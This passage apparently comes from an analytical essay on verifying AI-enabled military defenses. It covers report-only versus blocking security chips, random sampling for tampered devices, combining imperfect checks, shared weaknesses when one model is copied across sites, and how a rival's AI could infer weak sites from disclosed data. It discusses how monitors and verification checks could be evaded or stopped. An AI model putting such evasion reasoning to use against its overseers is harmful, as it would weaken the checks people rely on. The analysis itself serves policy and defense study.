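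Aarne and Petrie consider putting a security chip inside military drones. A chip that only reports on the drone would give a weak guarantee, because the owner could stop the reports at any moment and then attack. A chip that blocked forbidden actions would be stronger, but the owner might replace it when war broke out. Other countries would need to check that the chip was hard to replace, without learning too much about the rest of the drone. Aarne and Petrie also imagine an AI that can tell offense from defense and refuses to take part in attacks, but they call this "among the most speculative ideas" in their report. It isn't clear what such a drone should do about an enemy launcher about to fire from across the border.

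They reply that checks that either country can stop at any time may still last if both want them to continue and each can retaliate when the other stops. This is a good answer when a country needs months to turn its defenses into attacking forces, but a much weaker one if new software can do it overnight, because the rival would have only a few hours' warning.

Sabotage during manufacture would be hard to rule out too. Aarne and Petrie suggest picking about one in every thousand finished devices at random and testing it extensively. Inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if someone had tampered with 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance if someone had tampered with one. A single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

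Baker and colleagues think several imperfect checks could work together. They describe six, including security features in AI chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, the six together would have a 98 percent chance. Drexler similarly argues that countries can begin with imperfect checks and use them to build better ones. But many of the technical checks do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to evade them. A government that evaded one might be able to evade several in the same way.

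### Copies that fail together

Drexler's plan depends on building defenses in huge numbers, and the cheapest way to do that with AI is to copy one model, which gives every copy the same gaps. If a certain paint pattern hides a drone from the model at one power station, it will probably also hide it from the copies at other stations.

People who rely on a published average can't tell from it whether one trick would work at every site. Suppose all ten sites now stop 95 percent of attacks, so the average is 95 percent whichever models they run. If each site runs a different model, an attacker who finds a trick that works at one may have to start again at the next. If they all run the same model, the attacker can search for a trick at the least important site and then use it everywhere.

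Disclosing which model a country uses would therefore be risky, especially if attackers could get a copy to practice on. Drexler favors using several different AI systems that check each other, which should also reduce this risk. He does not measure how different the systems would have to be, and models that learned from similar data may share some weaknesses even if different companies made them. Using several models also makes disclosure harder, because the country would need a separate test or proof for each one.

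### What a rival's AI could work out

Limiting disclosure works only if the rival cannot infer what was withheld. Trask and colleagues warned in 2020 that people with enough other information can sometimes undo the anonymization of data, and mentioned that electricity meters can reveal which television channel a household is watching. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters as one way to check what AI chips are doing. At a defended site, such readings might show how heavily the system was loaded during an attack, and so how close it was to its limit.

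AI makes this kind of inference easier, as attackers have already shown with hints about software flaws. If the rival in the power station example knows that the new defenses stop 95 percent of attacks and the old ones stop 20 percent, it can work out from the 80 percent average that two of the ten sites still have the old equipment. Its AI could then search contracts, job advertisements and satellite photographs for signs of which two. If it confirmed that six sites had the new equipment, the two weak sites would be among the other four, and an attack on one of those four at random would succeed 42.5 percent of the time. Without any secret document leaking, the rival would have more than doubled its chance of success from the 20 percent it had with the average alone.

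Before publishing a report, a government could try the same thing by giving its own AI the draft and all the public information it could find, then asking it to identify the weak sites. If the AI succeeded, the government could hold the report back. Drexler expects AI to make such adversarial testing possible on a very large scale. But the government would not know what the rival's spies had already collected, and it could not test the report against a model that did not exist yet. It also could not take the report back after publishing it, so it would have to fix the weak sites before a better model found them.
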